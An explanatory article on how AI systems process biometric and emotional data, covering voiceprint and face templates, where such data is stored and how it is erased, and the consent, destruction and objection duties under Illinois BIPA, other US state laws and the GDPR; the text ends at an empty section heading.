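# Biometric and emotional data in AI systems: duties on opt-out, erasure and on-device or cloud processing

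## Biometric and emotional data, and where an AI system keeps them

Biometric data are data from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, fingerprint or way of walking, that software has processed so that it can recognise them. People use biometric data to unlock phones, border officers use them to check passports, and some companies use them to confirm that a caller is the customer. Emotion recognition software uses the same raw material to estimate how a person feels. Biometric and emotion recognition now rely mostly on machine-learning models.

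Depending on the place and use, organisations that use AI to process people's faces and voices may have to get consent before they start, stop when a person opts out, delete the data they hold, or accurately disclose whether processing happens on the person's own device or on a company's servers. Where the law requires consent, processing may not begin without it, while an opt-out only stops processing that would otherwise continue. The main sources of these duties are the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and which the UK keeps in its own version, and the EU AI Act of 2024. Most disputes about these duties eventually depend on what the software computed and where the result ended up.

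### How software recognises a person

Recognition starts with enrolment. Someone setting up face recognition on a phone holds it to their face from several angles, and the software reduces the images to a list of numbers, which it stores. *Biometric recognition*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a sample as the photograph or recording, features as the numbers that software extracts from it, and a template as features stored for later reference. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader. At each later attempt, the software takes a new sample, extracts its features in the same way and compares them with the template.

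Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, though real templates have many more. Suppose that enrolment gives the template (0.6, 0.8) and that a new scan of the same person gives (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a recent speaker-recognition system, uses to score pairs of recordings:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

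Both lists have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, the software accepts the scan. A stranger's scan of (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80, so the software rejects it. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would let the stranger in, while raising it to 0.97 would lock the owner out.

No setting eliminates both false matches, where the software wrongly accepts someone, and false non-matches, where it wrongly rejects someone. In *A Tale of Two Errors*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Greg Fiumara, who tests fingerprint software there, describes how the agency measures these errors. It runs millions of comparisons, separates the scores for pairs from the same person from those for pairs from different people, and counts each type of error.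 For a phone, he suggests, a good balance might be one false match in 10,000 attempts and one false non-match in 100,000. The buyer of a system may choose the balance. In the caller-authentication service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sold to call centres, the acceptance threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

Vendors often call a voice template a voiceprint, a term that overstates its reliability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, trace the term's popularity to a 1962 article by Lawrence Kersta, who compared pictures of speech by eye and reported 99.65% correct identifications. Forensic specialists have since rejected both the method and the analogy with fingerprints. Speakers produce a new signal each time they talk, and it changes with mood, age, health, speaking style and microphone. The numbers that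 modern software extracts reflect some of those conditions as well as the speaker, so a system that does very well on a test set can do much worse on other kinds of calls. Voice recognition can still be useful, but a match is an estimate of probability, as the ICO warns for every biometric system.

### Checking one person or searching many

Verification compares a new scan with one stored template to check whether a person is who they claim to be, as a passport gate does. Identification searches many templates to find out who a person is, as when a camera checks every shopper against a list of suspected thieves.

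The more templates a system searches, the more likely it is to return a false match. Fiumara's phone setting allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons. If comparisons were independent, searching 10,000 templates at that setting for someone who isn't enrolled would produce one false match on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one. Fiumara cautions that real search systems are more complicated than a series of one-to-one checks and that operators need different thresholds for them. Still, this rough calculation shows why a threshold that suits a phone would be reckless for a police database.

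A search also processes the faces of people who never enrolled. To check whether a shopper is on the list, the software must compute features from the shopper's face. The ICO treats this as full processing of biometric data for identification, whether or not there is a match, and even if the software deletes the features a moment later.

A plain recording is not by itself biometric data. In the ICO's example, a company records a meeting. The recording is personal data because a colleague might recognise a speaker. It becomes a source of biometric data when the company buys software that enrols the participants and labels who said what. From then on, under the UK GDPR, the company is handling special-category data, a class of sensitive data that also includes health data.

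### Guessing a feeling

Emotion recognition can use the same recording for a different purpose, without enrolment or a stored template. A model trained on labelled examples takes features such as pitch and loudness and returns a label or a score. The output may be as crude as "negative", "neutral" or "positive", the three options in AWS's *Using Amazon Chime SDK voice analytics*, the manual for another Amazon product. A score of 0.8 for anger does not identify anyone, but it becomes information about a person once someone files it under that person's name or number.

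The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give examples of what counts. Detecting that a newsreader is smiling is not emotion recognition, but inferring that the newsreader is happy is. Inferring anger from someone's typing rhythm also counts, because typing rhythm is behavioural biometric data, but inferring it from the words of a text does not. Pain and fatigue are excluded because they are physical states.

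The word "biometric" covers more in the AI Act than in the GDPR. The GDPR's definition includes only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission treats the omission as significant. On its reading, voice features used only to score anger can count as biometric under the AI Act without meeting the GDPR's test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under a recital of the AI Act, its definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. That would narrow the category again and could exclude many emotion tools, since few of them need to identify anyone.

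### A call centre and its vendor

Suppose a call centre buys a tool from a software vendor. When a customer first calls, an agent checks their identity in the usual way while the tool makes a voiceprint in the background. On later calls, the tool compares the caller's voice with that voiceprint. During every call, it also scores the caller's anger from 0 to 1 and shows the score to the agent.

Speaker recognition and tone analysis have both been sold as commercial products. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes a service that needed 30 seconds of speech to enrol a caller and, by default, 10 seconds to verify one, with no set phrase to repeat. AWS set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID. Its Chime voice analytics combines a search for known speakers with tone analysis, but AWS warns that the search is not designed for verifying identity.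 A call centre that used it to verify callers would be going against AWS's guidance and would probably soon face a dispute over who is responsible for mistakes.

Under the EU's GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A developer ("provider" in the AI Act) builds the AI model or system, and a deployer uses it on people.

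In the simplest arrangement, the call centre is the controller and deployer, and the vendor is the developer and processor. But if the vendor's software runs entirely on the call centre's machines and the vendor never receives a call, it is a developer but not a processor. If the vendor keeps callers' recordings to improve its own product, it is acting outside the call centre's instructions, and the ICO (2024) regards a provider that uses personal data for its own purposes as a likely controller for that use.

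### Six places where the data can sit

A caller who asks the call centre to "delete my data" may have left traces in six places.

| Place | What it holds in the call centre's case | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | The audio of the call | Vendor's servers, perhaps with a copy at the call centre |
| Template | The voiceprint, filed under a customer number | Vendor's servers |
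| Inferred score | "Anger 0.8", with date and time | Vendor, and the call centre's customer records |
| Logs and backups | Records of each match and score; nightly copies of the databases | Both |
| Training set | Clips of calls that the vendor kept to improve the model | Vendor |
| Model weights | The numbers that training adjusted, in the next version of the tool | Vendor, and every customer that runs a copy |

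Deletion gets harder further down the table, mainly because the data is less closely linked to the caller's name and exists in more copies.

The recording and the template are ordinary records with an identifier attached. In Amazon's Voice ID, one command removed a caller's voiceprints at once and the associated recordings within 24 hours, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID speaker, watchlist, and fraudster management APIs*. Both the recording and the template have to be deleted, because anyone who keeps the recording can compute the template again in seconds, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the biometric data from the template. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) is one of several methods that rebuild realistic faces from leaked face templates, and a person can't replace their face as they would a leaked password.

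The score is small and easy to copy. An agent may put it in a note on the customer's account, a manager may include it in a monthly report, and no single command deletes every copy. Backups are also difficult because they are usually snapshots of a whole database, which makes it awkward to remove one person's entry. Many organisations wait for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The ICO expects an organisation that must erase biometric data to take steps to delete it from backups too, but practice lags behind. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its report on erasure, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), in February 2026. According to MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026), the report's seven main challenges include deleting data from backups.

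Training sets may not include a customer identifier, because engineers often cut calls into short clips and remove the customer number. This protects privacy but makes it harder to delete a caller's data on request. To find the clips, the vendor might have to compute a voiceprint of the caller and search for matches, which is the kind of processing the caller wanted to stop.

A model's weights contain no separate entry for a caller that could be deleted. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of values for each example, so one caller's influence is spread across all of them and mixed with everyone else's. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the caller's clips, but the computation required may be far out of proportion to one request. Machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen data without starting over, aims to do this with less computation.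 A draft amendment to the GDPR, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let developers protect sensitive data that entered a model by accident, instead of erasing it, where erasure would mean re-engineering the model.

Some recognition systems store no customer data in their weights. *HyVox* (2026), a design for recognising speakers on a low-power chip, keeps its weights fixed after the initial training. The device enrols a speaker from 60 seconds of speech, averages the features of 29 overlapping three-second windows, and stores the resulting 32 numbers in a small gallery. Only that gallery differs from one set of users to another, so deleting a user's entry and any leftover audio is enough to erase their data. Whether the last two rows of the table apply to the call centre's customers therefore depends on how the vendor chose to train its system, which a caller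 cannot see.

### Three designs

In an on-device design, the person's own phone, computer or wearable captures the sample, computes the template and makes the comparison. The ICO describes a version for logging in to services in which only a token proving that the check succeeded leaves the device, so a thief who breaks into the company's servers finds no templates there. However, the company has less control over how the check works and may find it harder to spot security threats. Engineers call computation on a local camera or sensor edge processing. This also keeps the data local, but a shopper has no more control over a shop's camera than over a distant server.

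In a cloud design, the device does little more than capture sound or images. With Amazon's Voice ID, for example, AWS stored callers' audio, voiceprints and identifiers, and encrypted them with a key that the call centre supplied. Deletion is simple to order because the data are in known databases, but the caller has to trust both the call centre and AWS to carry it out.

Mixed designs split the work between the device and the cloud, and the split can be hard to see. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, which a US appeals court decided in August 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that the photo app on Samsung phones scanned each new picture for faces, made a template of every face it found, and grouped pictures of the same person, keeping the templates in the phone's memory. Until September 2021, users could also back up their photographs to Samsung's cloud. The plaintiffs inferred that the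 templates were uploaded with the photographs, but the court said that this did not follow and that they had offered nothing to support it. The Council's draft covers another mixed design, in which the company stores an encrypted template but only the person holds the key.

The call centre could also combine on-device and cloud processing. Its app might make and check the voiceprint on the customer's phone, while the call audio still goes to the vendor's servers for the anger score. A notice saying "your voiceprint never leaves your phone" would then be true, but customers might wrongly assume that the recording stays there too.

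## From 2008: consent and destruction rules in US biometric law

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), the first US statute on private companies' use of biometric data, in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch. The California company had put kiosks across Illinois where shoppers could pay for groceries with a fingerprint. According to *Untag Me*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, a bankruptcy court had approved the sale of the company's database, which held the fingerprints and financial details of thousands of Illinois consumers.

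The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) opens with the legislators' reasons for passing it. The government can replace a leaked social security number but not a face or finger, so someone whose biometric data leaks "has no recourse". The legislators also worried that distrust was keeping many people from using finger-scan payment, which large companies were testing in Chicago grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The Act therefore allows companies to use biometric data under conditions that mostly apply before anything goes wrong, since money paid after a leak cannot undo it. *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (Ferrero, 2025) recounts that the bill passed unanimously, with no debate and little press attention, and that for years nobody sued under it.

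### Section 15, step by step

BIPA protects a "biometric identifier", which means a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", which means any information based on an identifier and used to identify a person, however it is converted or stored. Photographs are excluded from both categories. The Act binds only private bodies, and it exempts government contractors while they work for an agency and financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. A voiceprint tool can therefore be subject to BIPA in a retailer's call centre but not in a bank's.

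Section 15 sets out the duties, beginning in 15(a) with retention and destruction. A company that possesses biometric data must publish a written policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for permanent destruction. It must destroy the data once the original purpose has been met or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. If a customer of the call centre closes her account in March 2026, the purpose of her voiceprint has ended and the call centre must destroy it then. If she keeps the account but has no further contact with the company after that month, it must destroy the voiceprint by March 2029 at the latest. In neither case does she have to ask. The company must also follow its own schedule unless a court's warrant or subpoena requires otherwise.

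The Act gives no date by which the policy must exist, but in *Mora v. J&M Plating, Inc* (2022) the Illinois Appellate Court held that the duty to have one arises as soon as a company possesses the data. The court reversed a trial judge who had accepted an employer's argument that, without a deadline, it could write the policy whenever it liked. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois appeals court holds that BIPA Section 15(a) requires retention and destruction* (2022) explains that a policy written after collection is too late.

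Under 15(b), before a company collects or otherwise obtains anyone's biometric data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, tell them in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data, and receive a written release. A call centre breaks this rule if it makes a voiceprint in the background during a customer's first call. The usual recorded message that the company may record calls for quality would not meet the requirements, because it is spoken and does not mention a voiceprint.

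Under BIPA, a written release means informed written consent or, since 2024, an electronic signature, which can be a click made with the intent to sign. An employer can also make signing a release a condition of the job. A worker who objects to a fingerprint time clock may have to sign or work elsewhere, so the consent rule does more to inform employees about the scan than to give them a choice.

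Section 15(c) of BIPA bars a company from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from biometric data, even with the person's consent. Section 15(d) allows disclosure only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person asked for, a law requires it, or a court has issued a warrant or subpoena. Sending voiceprints to a vendor's servers is disclosure, so a call centre would ordinarily need its customers' consent for that as well as for collecting the voiceprints. When the vendor itself owes duties under BIPA is disputed. Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with reasonable care by the standards of its industry, and at least as well as it protects other confidential data, such as PINs and social security numbers.

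### Texas and Washington

Two other states have statutes devoted to biometric data. Texas enacted the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI), and Washington followed with its own in 2017.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent, which need not be in writing | Notice, consent, or a way to prevent later commercial use |
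| Destruction deadline | When the purpose is met, or three years after the last interaction if that is sooner | Within a reasonable time, and at most one year after the purpose ends | No fixed date; only as long as reasonably necessary |
| Who may sue | Any person aggrieved | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Amount | $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 for each violation | Penalties under the state's consumer protection law |

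The Texas deadline can allow longer storage than the Illinois one, although it looks stricter, because it starts only when the purpose ends. If a customer keeps an account open for ten years without calling, a Texas company could still have the voiceprint on file, whereas the three-year limit would have required an Illinois company to destroy it. Washington has the loosest rule on collection. A company there can enrol people in a database without consent if it gives them a way to opt out of later commercial use.

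In 2025, Texas amended CUBI to let developers train AI models on biometric identifiers without meeting the law's requirements, unless the resulting system is used to identify particular people. If someone later uses such a system for commercial identification, the consent, disclosure and destruction requirements apply again, according to Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy*. A developer that trained on faces without consent would then need to seek it from people it may be unable to contact. The amendment also specifies that a picture online does not amount to consent unless the person in it posted it.

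Other states have mostly added biometric data to general privacy laws. According to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026), Colorado's 2024 amendment includes more prescriptive deletion rules than BIPA's. Washington has a second law, the My Health My Data Act, in force since March 2024, which classes biometric data as consumer health data. Its definition covers data at an earlier stage than BIPA's. StateScoop reports that it includes face images and voice recordings from which a company could extract a template, so the call centre's plain recordings might count. Private plaintiffs can sue under the act, but must show an injury to their business or property.

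Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric statute, but the sums can still be large. Texas sued Meta over the face templates that Facebook had made from users' photographs, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. An attorney general's office can take on only a few cases at a time, however, and tends to choose large companies, so it is unlikely to sue a plumbing firm over a fingerprint clock. In Illinois, where individuals can sue, firms of that size were commonly taken to court.

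### Lawsuits without a leak

Section 20 of BIPA gives a right to sue to "any person aggrieved by a violation". Without proving a loss, a successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is greater. The defendant may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Defendants' potential liability therefore depended heavily on how courts interpreted "aggrieved" and "each".

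The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted "aggrieved" in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019. An amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass. His mother sued, alleging that nobody had given written notice or asked for a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. Six Flags argued that a person who has lost nothing isn't aggrieved. The court disagreed, holding that the Act gives people a right to control their biometric data and that a company that ignores the procedure has already taken that right away. It wrote that BIPA gives people "the power to say no by withholding consent", a phrase the appeal judges in *Mora* later quoted.

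After *Rosenbach*, a lawyer could sue with only a group of people whose biometric data a company had collected without signed consent forms. Such groups were easy to identify at employers with fingerprint time clocks, because the employers knew exactly who had used them. Facebook paid its Illinois users $650 million to settle a suit over the photo-tagging feature that Texas later challenged.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court held by four votes to three that a claim arises at every scan and at every transmission of the data to someone else. Latrina Cothron, a White Castle manager, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the restaurant's computers. The company argued that any claim had arisen only once, at her first scan after the Act came into force in 2008, so her suit, filed a decade later, was too late. The ruling meant that her suit was not too late, and it also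 multiplied the damages that she and everyone else who scanned in and out of work could claim. White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion.

Biometric Update's *US states keep whacking at biometric privacy laws* reports that supporters of such large sums argued that a stolen template puts a person at serious risk, so a company that misuses one should face serious risk too. The dissenting justices thought that a person loses control of a fingerprint once, when the company first obtains it. The majority responded to the $17 billion figure by saying that damages under BIPA are discretionary. According to the National Law Review, the court found nothing in the Act suggesting that legislators wanted awards to cause "the financial destruction of a business". The justices also invited the legislature to clarify its intention.

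In August 2024 the legislature amended the law to treat repeated collection of the same identifier, from the same person and by the same method, as a single violation with at most one recovery. The same rule applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. NPR Illinois (2024) reported that businesses had also wanted time to correct a violation before anyone could sue, arguing that no breach had led to the theft of people's fingerprints, but the legislature did not grant this.

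### What one employee could claim, before and after

In this example, an employee scans a finger 500 times a year, on arriving and leaving on each of 250 workdays, for an employer that never gave written notice or obtained a release. The first two rows include only the unlawful collection under 15(b). The last two also include 500 disclosures under 15(d), on the assumption that the clock sends every scan to the same outside vendor without consent.

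| Violation | Before the amendment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, negligent | 500 × $1,000 = $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Collection, intentional or reckless | 500 × $5,000 = $2,500,000 | $5,000 |
| Collection and disclosure, negligent | 1,000 × $1,000 = $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Collection and disclosure, intentional or reckless | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5,000,000 | $10,000 |

The "before" figures are maximums, since a judge could award less. The "after" figures can rise a little. If the employer replaces the finger clock with a face scanner and again skips the release, the employee can claim a second time, because the employer has collected a different identifier by a different method. Sending the scans to a second vendor can also raise the figures, because it adds another recipient. The amendment does not mention 15(a), so it does not cap a claim over a missing destruction policy, though the number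 of scans would hardly matter in such a claim.

For a company with 1,000 such employees, the maximum for negligent collection falls from $500 million to $1 million. A class action is still worthwhile at that amount, especially as the company may have to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers. With 15 employees the maximum is $15,000, so fewer such suits will probably be filed.

### Whether the cap applies to older cases

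Thousands of scans took place before the August 2024 amendment, which did not specify whether its cap applied to pending lawsuits. Federal trial judges in three cases held that the cap did not apply. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, reversed those rulings in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. Chief Judge Michael Brennan wrote for a unanimous panel.

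Illinois courts apply changes in procedure or remedy to pending cases, but apply changes in substantive rights and duties only to later conduct. The Seventh Circuit put the amendment in the first category for two reasons, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The legislature amended section 20, on damages, but not section 15, on what companies must do, and the new wording concerns what a plaintiff can recover. *Cothron* makes it easier to see a cut from $500,000 to $1,000 as procedural, because if damages were always discretionary, no employee was ever entitled to the larger sum.

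*Clay* is a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges do not have to follow it. Lawyers nevertheless expect it to push settlements down, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

The lawsuits have continued. A federal judge allowed a workers' class action against Universal Intermodal, one of the companies in the *Clay* appeals, to proceed (Law360, *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*). Union Pacific lost its argument that it was exempt as a government contractor, so potentially thousands of truck drivers can pursue it over fingerprint scans (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*). Even one recovery per person can add up to a large sum. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, puts Apple's exposure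 at up to $32.5 billion, equal to 6.5 million recoveries of $5,000. Apple's defence may be stronger than that figure suggests, since the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung days later over face templates that stayed on users' phones.

### Glasses and the health-care exclusion

With damages capped, companies have more to gain from arguing that BIPA does not cover their data. They can invoke the exclusion for information taken from a patient in a health-care setting, or collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Gunnar Optiks, an eyewear seller, had a tool on its website that showed shoppers how frames would look on their faces. William Clements sued, alleging that the tool scanned faces and transmitted the data without the notice and consent that BIPA requires. Gunnar argued that the health-care exclusion covered the data, and the trial judge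 dismissed the case.

On 10 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived the class action against Gunnar Optiks over its virtual try-on tool. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the service "seems to be aesthetic, not medical" and that "[b]etter-appearing glasses are not medical treatment", according to DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), an account by the plaintiff's lawyers. He also gave weight to the word "under". If the exclusion covers health care under HIPAA, a company relying on it presumably has to comply with HIPAA, and nobody had yet established whether Gunnar did. The ruling doesn't settle whether the exclusion applies, and Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* also reports that the judges wanted more evidence. But a retailer can no longer count on ending such a case at the outset by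 pointing out that glasses correct eyesight.

### Is a template biometric data?

A more ambitious proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3122* (2026), would change the Act's definition of "biometric identifier". Under the bill, which Senator Chris Balkema introduced in February 2026, the term would no longer include information that a company has converted into a mathematical representation, such as a string of numbers, "that cannot be used to recreate the biometric identifier". A separate clause would exempt time clocks and door locks that work this way from the Act, which would end most employee suits over clocking in.

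The bill would also let companies collect biometric data without notice or a release when the purpose is to prevent theft or fraud or to control access to property, provided that they use the data only for security, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and document a process for deleting it. BIPA's definition of "person" would exclude anyone with whom the company has no knowing contact, which could leave out passers-by whose faces a shop's camera scans. People would have one year to sue and would first have to give the company 30 days to correct the violation. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3122* (2026) is the bill's referral to the Senate's Assignments Committee on the day it was introduced. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838* (2025), proposes largely the same changes.

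Beyond Illinois, legislatures across the country are considering an exemption of this type, according to Jordan Francis's *It's Just Math* (Future of Privacy Forum, September 2026).

One argument against BIPA is that it punishes employers for missing paperwork when no one has been hurt. Legislators in 2008 were worried about the theft of biometric data. If a thief steals a time clock's database and finds only templates, which are numbers that nobody can turn back into fingerprints, the employees' fingerprints are still private. Vendors also use different formats, so a template from one system may be useless in another. The absence of known thefts supports this argument.

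Opponents can point out that recognition doesn't require reconstructing the original finger or face. Even a template of two numbers, too few to reconstruct a face, can be enough to distinguish its owner from a stranger. A company that holds millions of irreversible templates can still search them to identify someone who walks into a shop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Biometrics and Public Policy* (2025), a training presentation for officials in Washington state, says that people typically cannot change a template after a breach, although it mentions advanced encryption as a possible mitigation.

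The wording also has a practical weakness, because whether anyone can recreate a face from a template depends on the attacks available at the time, such as *CLIP-FTI*. A company could be exempt when it collects the data, obtain no releases, and then lose the exemption when a researcher publishes a better attack. The theft argument has some force for a well-designed fingerprint clock in one workplace, but it has little bearing on a searchable database of faces, which the bill's definition would exempt on the same terms.

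In the second half of 2026 the dispute moved to Governor JB Pritzker's POWER Act, a bill to regulate data centres' use of energy and water. A construction union, Operating Engineers Local 150, wanted the bill to include changes to BIPA because it believed BIPA was driving projects to other states. According to ISACo's *BIPA Changes Emerge as Key Issue in Illinois Data Center Debate* (2026), labour groups proposed that enforcement focus more on misuse or disclosure, such as a breach, and less on collection without consent. The state's trial lawyers replied that Illinois already has more data centres than most states. The ACLU of Illinois objected that unauthorised collection is itself the harm BIPA exists to prevent, which is the reasoning of *Rosenbach*.

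Narrower ideas were also under discussion, including a modified standard for AI modelling that would leave employers' consent duties unchanged, and protection for data centres that only store or transmit customers' data. Ann Williams, who chairs the House Executive Committee, doubted that lawmakers would accept sweeping cuts to BIPA but thought the data-storage proposal more workable. *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reported on 2 December that the POWER Act talks had broken down in the autumn session. *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) describes the legislature's short session in January as the bill's last chance.

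## From 2018: objection and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's GDPR leaves little doubt that a template counts as biometric data, a question Illinois legislators are still debating. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. A template meets this definition even if nobody could rebuild a face from it, because it can still identify the person.

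Biometric data become special-category data under Article 9 when an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The other special categories include health data, genetic data and data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing any of these data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

### Why an opt-out usually comes too late

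To process ordinary personal data, an organisation needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent. Many companies prefer legitimate interest, which allows them to process data without asking for consent, provided that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interests.

The exceptions in Article 9 do not include legitimate interest or the needs of a contract. Several cover matters that have little to do with a company's customers, such as medical treatment, public health and archives. Others depend on a specific law, for example one that authorises biometric checks in the substantial public interest. Member states can also add their own conditions. A company that wants to use voiceprints to shorten calls can usually rely only on explicit consent.

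Suppose the call centre makes a voiceprint during a customer's first call, then texts her an offer to delete it if she replies "no", and she ignores the text. Silence is not consent under the GDPR, so the call centre has been breaking the law since it made the voiceprint. If she had replied "no", deleting the voiceprint would have ended the violation, but the earlier processing would still have been unlawful.

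Consent must also be freely given. A customer who refuses must still be able to use the service, so the call centre needs another way to check her identity, such as a PIN. Illinois allows employers to make consent a condition of the job, but such consent would probably be invalid in the EU, because consent is doubtful under the GDPR where one side has much more power than the other.

### The gap for mood scores

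The call centre needs explicit consent before its software confirms who the customer is, but it may not need consent to score her anger on the same call. Voice features that could not single her out are not biometric data under Article 4(14). Features that could single her out still fall outside Article 9 if the call centre does not use them to identify anyone. The GDPR applies to the score in her file, but the call centre may try to rely on legitimate interest, in which case it would have to tell her about the scoring but not ask her permission.

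Article 9 applies when a score reveals one of the traits it lists. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal the trait only by inference. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, where a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, software that flags signs of depression in a voice produces health data, whatever the vendor calls the output. One low mood score probably doesn't reveal anything about health, but a year of low scores that a manager reads as illness might, and there is no clear line between the two.

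### Withdrawing consent and erasing the voiceprint

Under Article 7(3), a customer who agreed to a voiceprint can withdraw her consent at any time without saying why. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was, so if she enrolled by saying "yes" to an agent, the call centre cannot make her post a signed form to withdraw. Checks that the software ran before she withdrew remain lawful.

Ending the checks leaves the voiceprint in the database. To have it deleted, she needs Article 17, the right to erasure, which applies on six grounds. One is that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for the processing, which it seldom has for a voiceprint. The others are that the company no longer needs the data, that the person has successfully objected, that the processing was unlawful, that another law requires deletion, and that an online service collected the data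 from a child on the basis of consent. A customer whose voiceprint was made without her consent has no consent to withdraw, but she can rely on the processing being unlawful.

Article 17 places the duty to erase directly on the controller, so the call centre should delete the voiceprint once a ground for erasure applies, whether or not the customer asks. Unlike the Illinois statute, the GDPR sets no fixed maximum retention period, so the company has to decide how long it needs the data and be able to justify that decision.

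The right to erasure has exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims and legal duties to keep records. EU financial rules, for instance, require investment firms to keep recordings of clients' phone orders for five years. A firm must therefore refuse to erase such a recording, but it must still delete the voiceprint, which the rules do not require it to keep. The client's only protection then is that the firm cannot legally recompute the voiceprint from the recording without fresh consent.

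Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks. In the call centre's case, the recipients include the vendor. If the vendor is a processor, it must follow the instruction to delete. A recipient that is itself a controller must work out whether Article 17 obliges it to delete too. The customer may then have to send it a request herself, so the list of recipients is useful to her.

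### Objecting to the score

If the call centre relies on legitimate interest to score a customer's anger, her main remedy is the right to object under Article 21. She must give grounds relating to her particular situation, for example that a speech disorder makes her sound angry and agents are curt with her as a result. The call centre must then stop scoring her calls unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A general wish to coach its agents would hardly be a compelling reason to keep scoring one caller. Until the dispute is settled, she can require the call centre under Article 18 to store the data without using them. If she succeeds, she can also have the past scores erased.

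She can object to the use of her data for direct marketing without giving grounds, and the company cannot refuse. If the call centre uses the score to time a sales offer, she can stop that use by objecting.

The right to object in Article 21 covers only processing based on legitimate interest or on a public task. Someone who has consented can withdraw consent instead, but when a company processes data because a contract requires it, the person can do neither. The legal basis a company chooses at the start therefore affects what people can stop later.

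### Decisions without a human

Article 22 in principle forbids decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A voice check that locks a customer out of her bank account, with nobody reviewing the mismatch, could be such a decision. A company may still make one if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. If the decision uses special-category data such as a voiceprint, a contract is no longer enough, and the bank needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

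In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another organisation draws strongly on it. Displaying an anger score on an agent's screen is not in itself a decision. But if a company cancelled the contract of every customer who scored above 0.9 on three calls, the decision might still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicked the final button.

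### One month, or three

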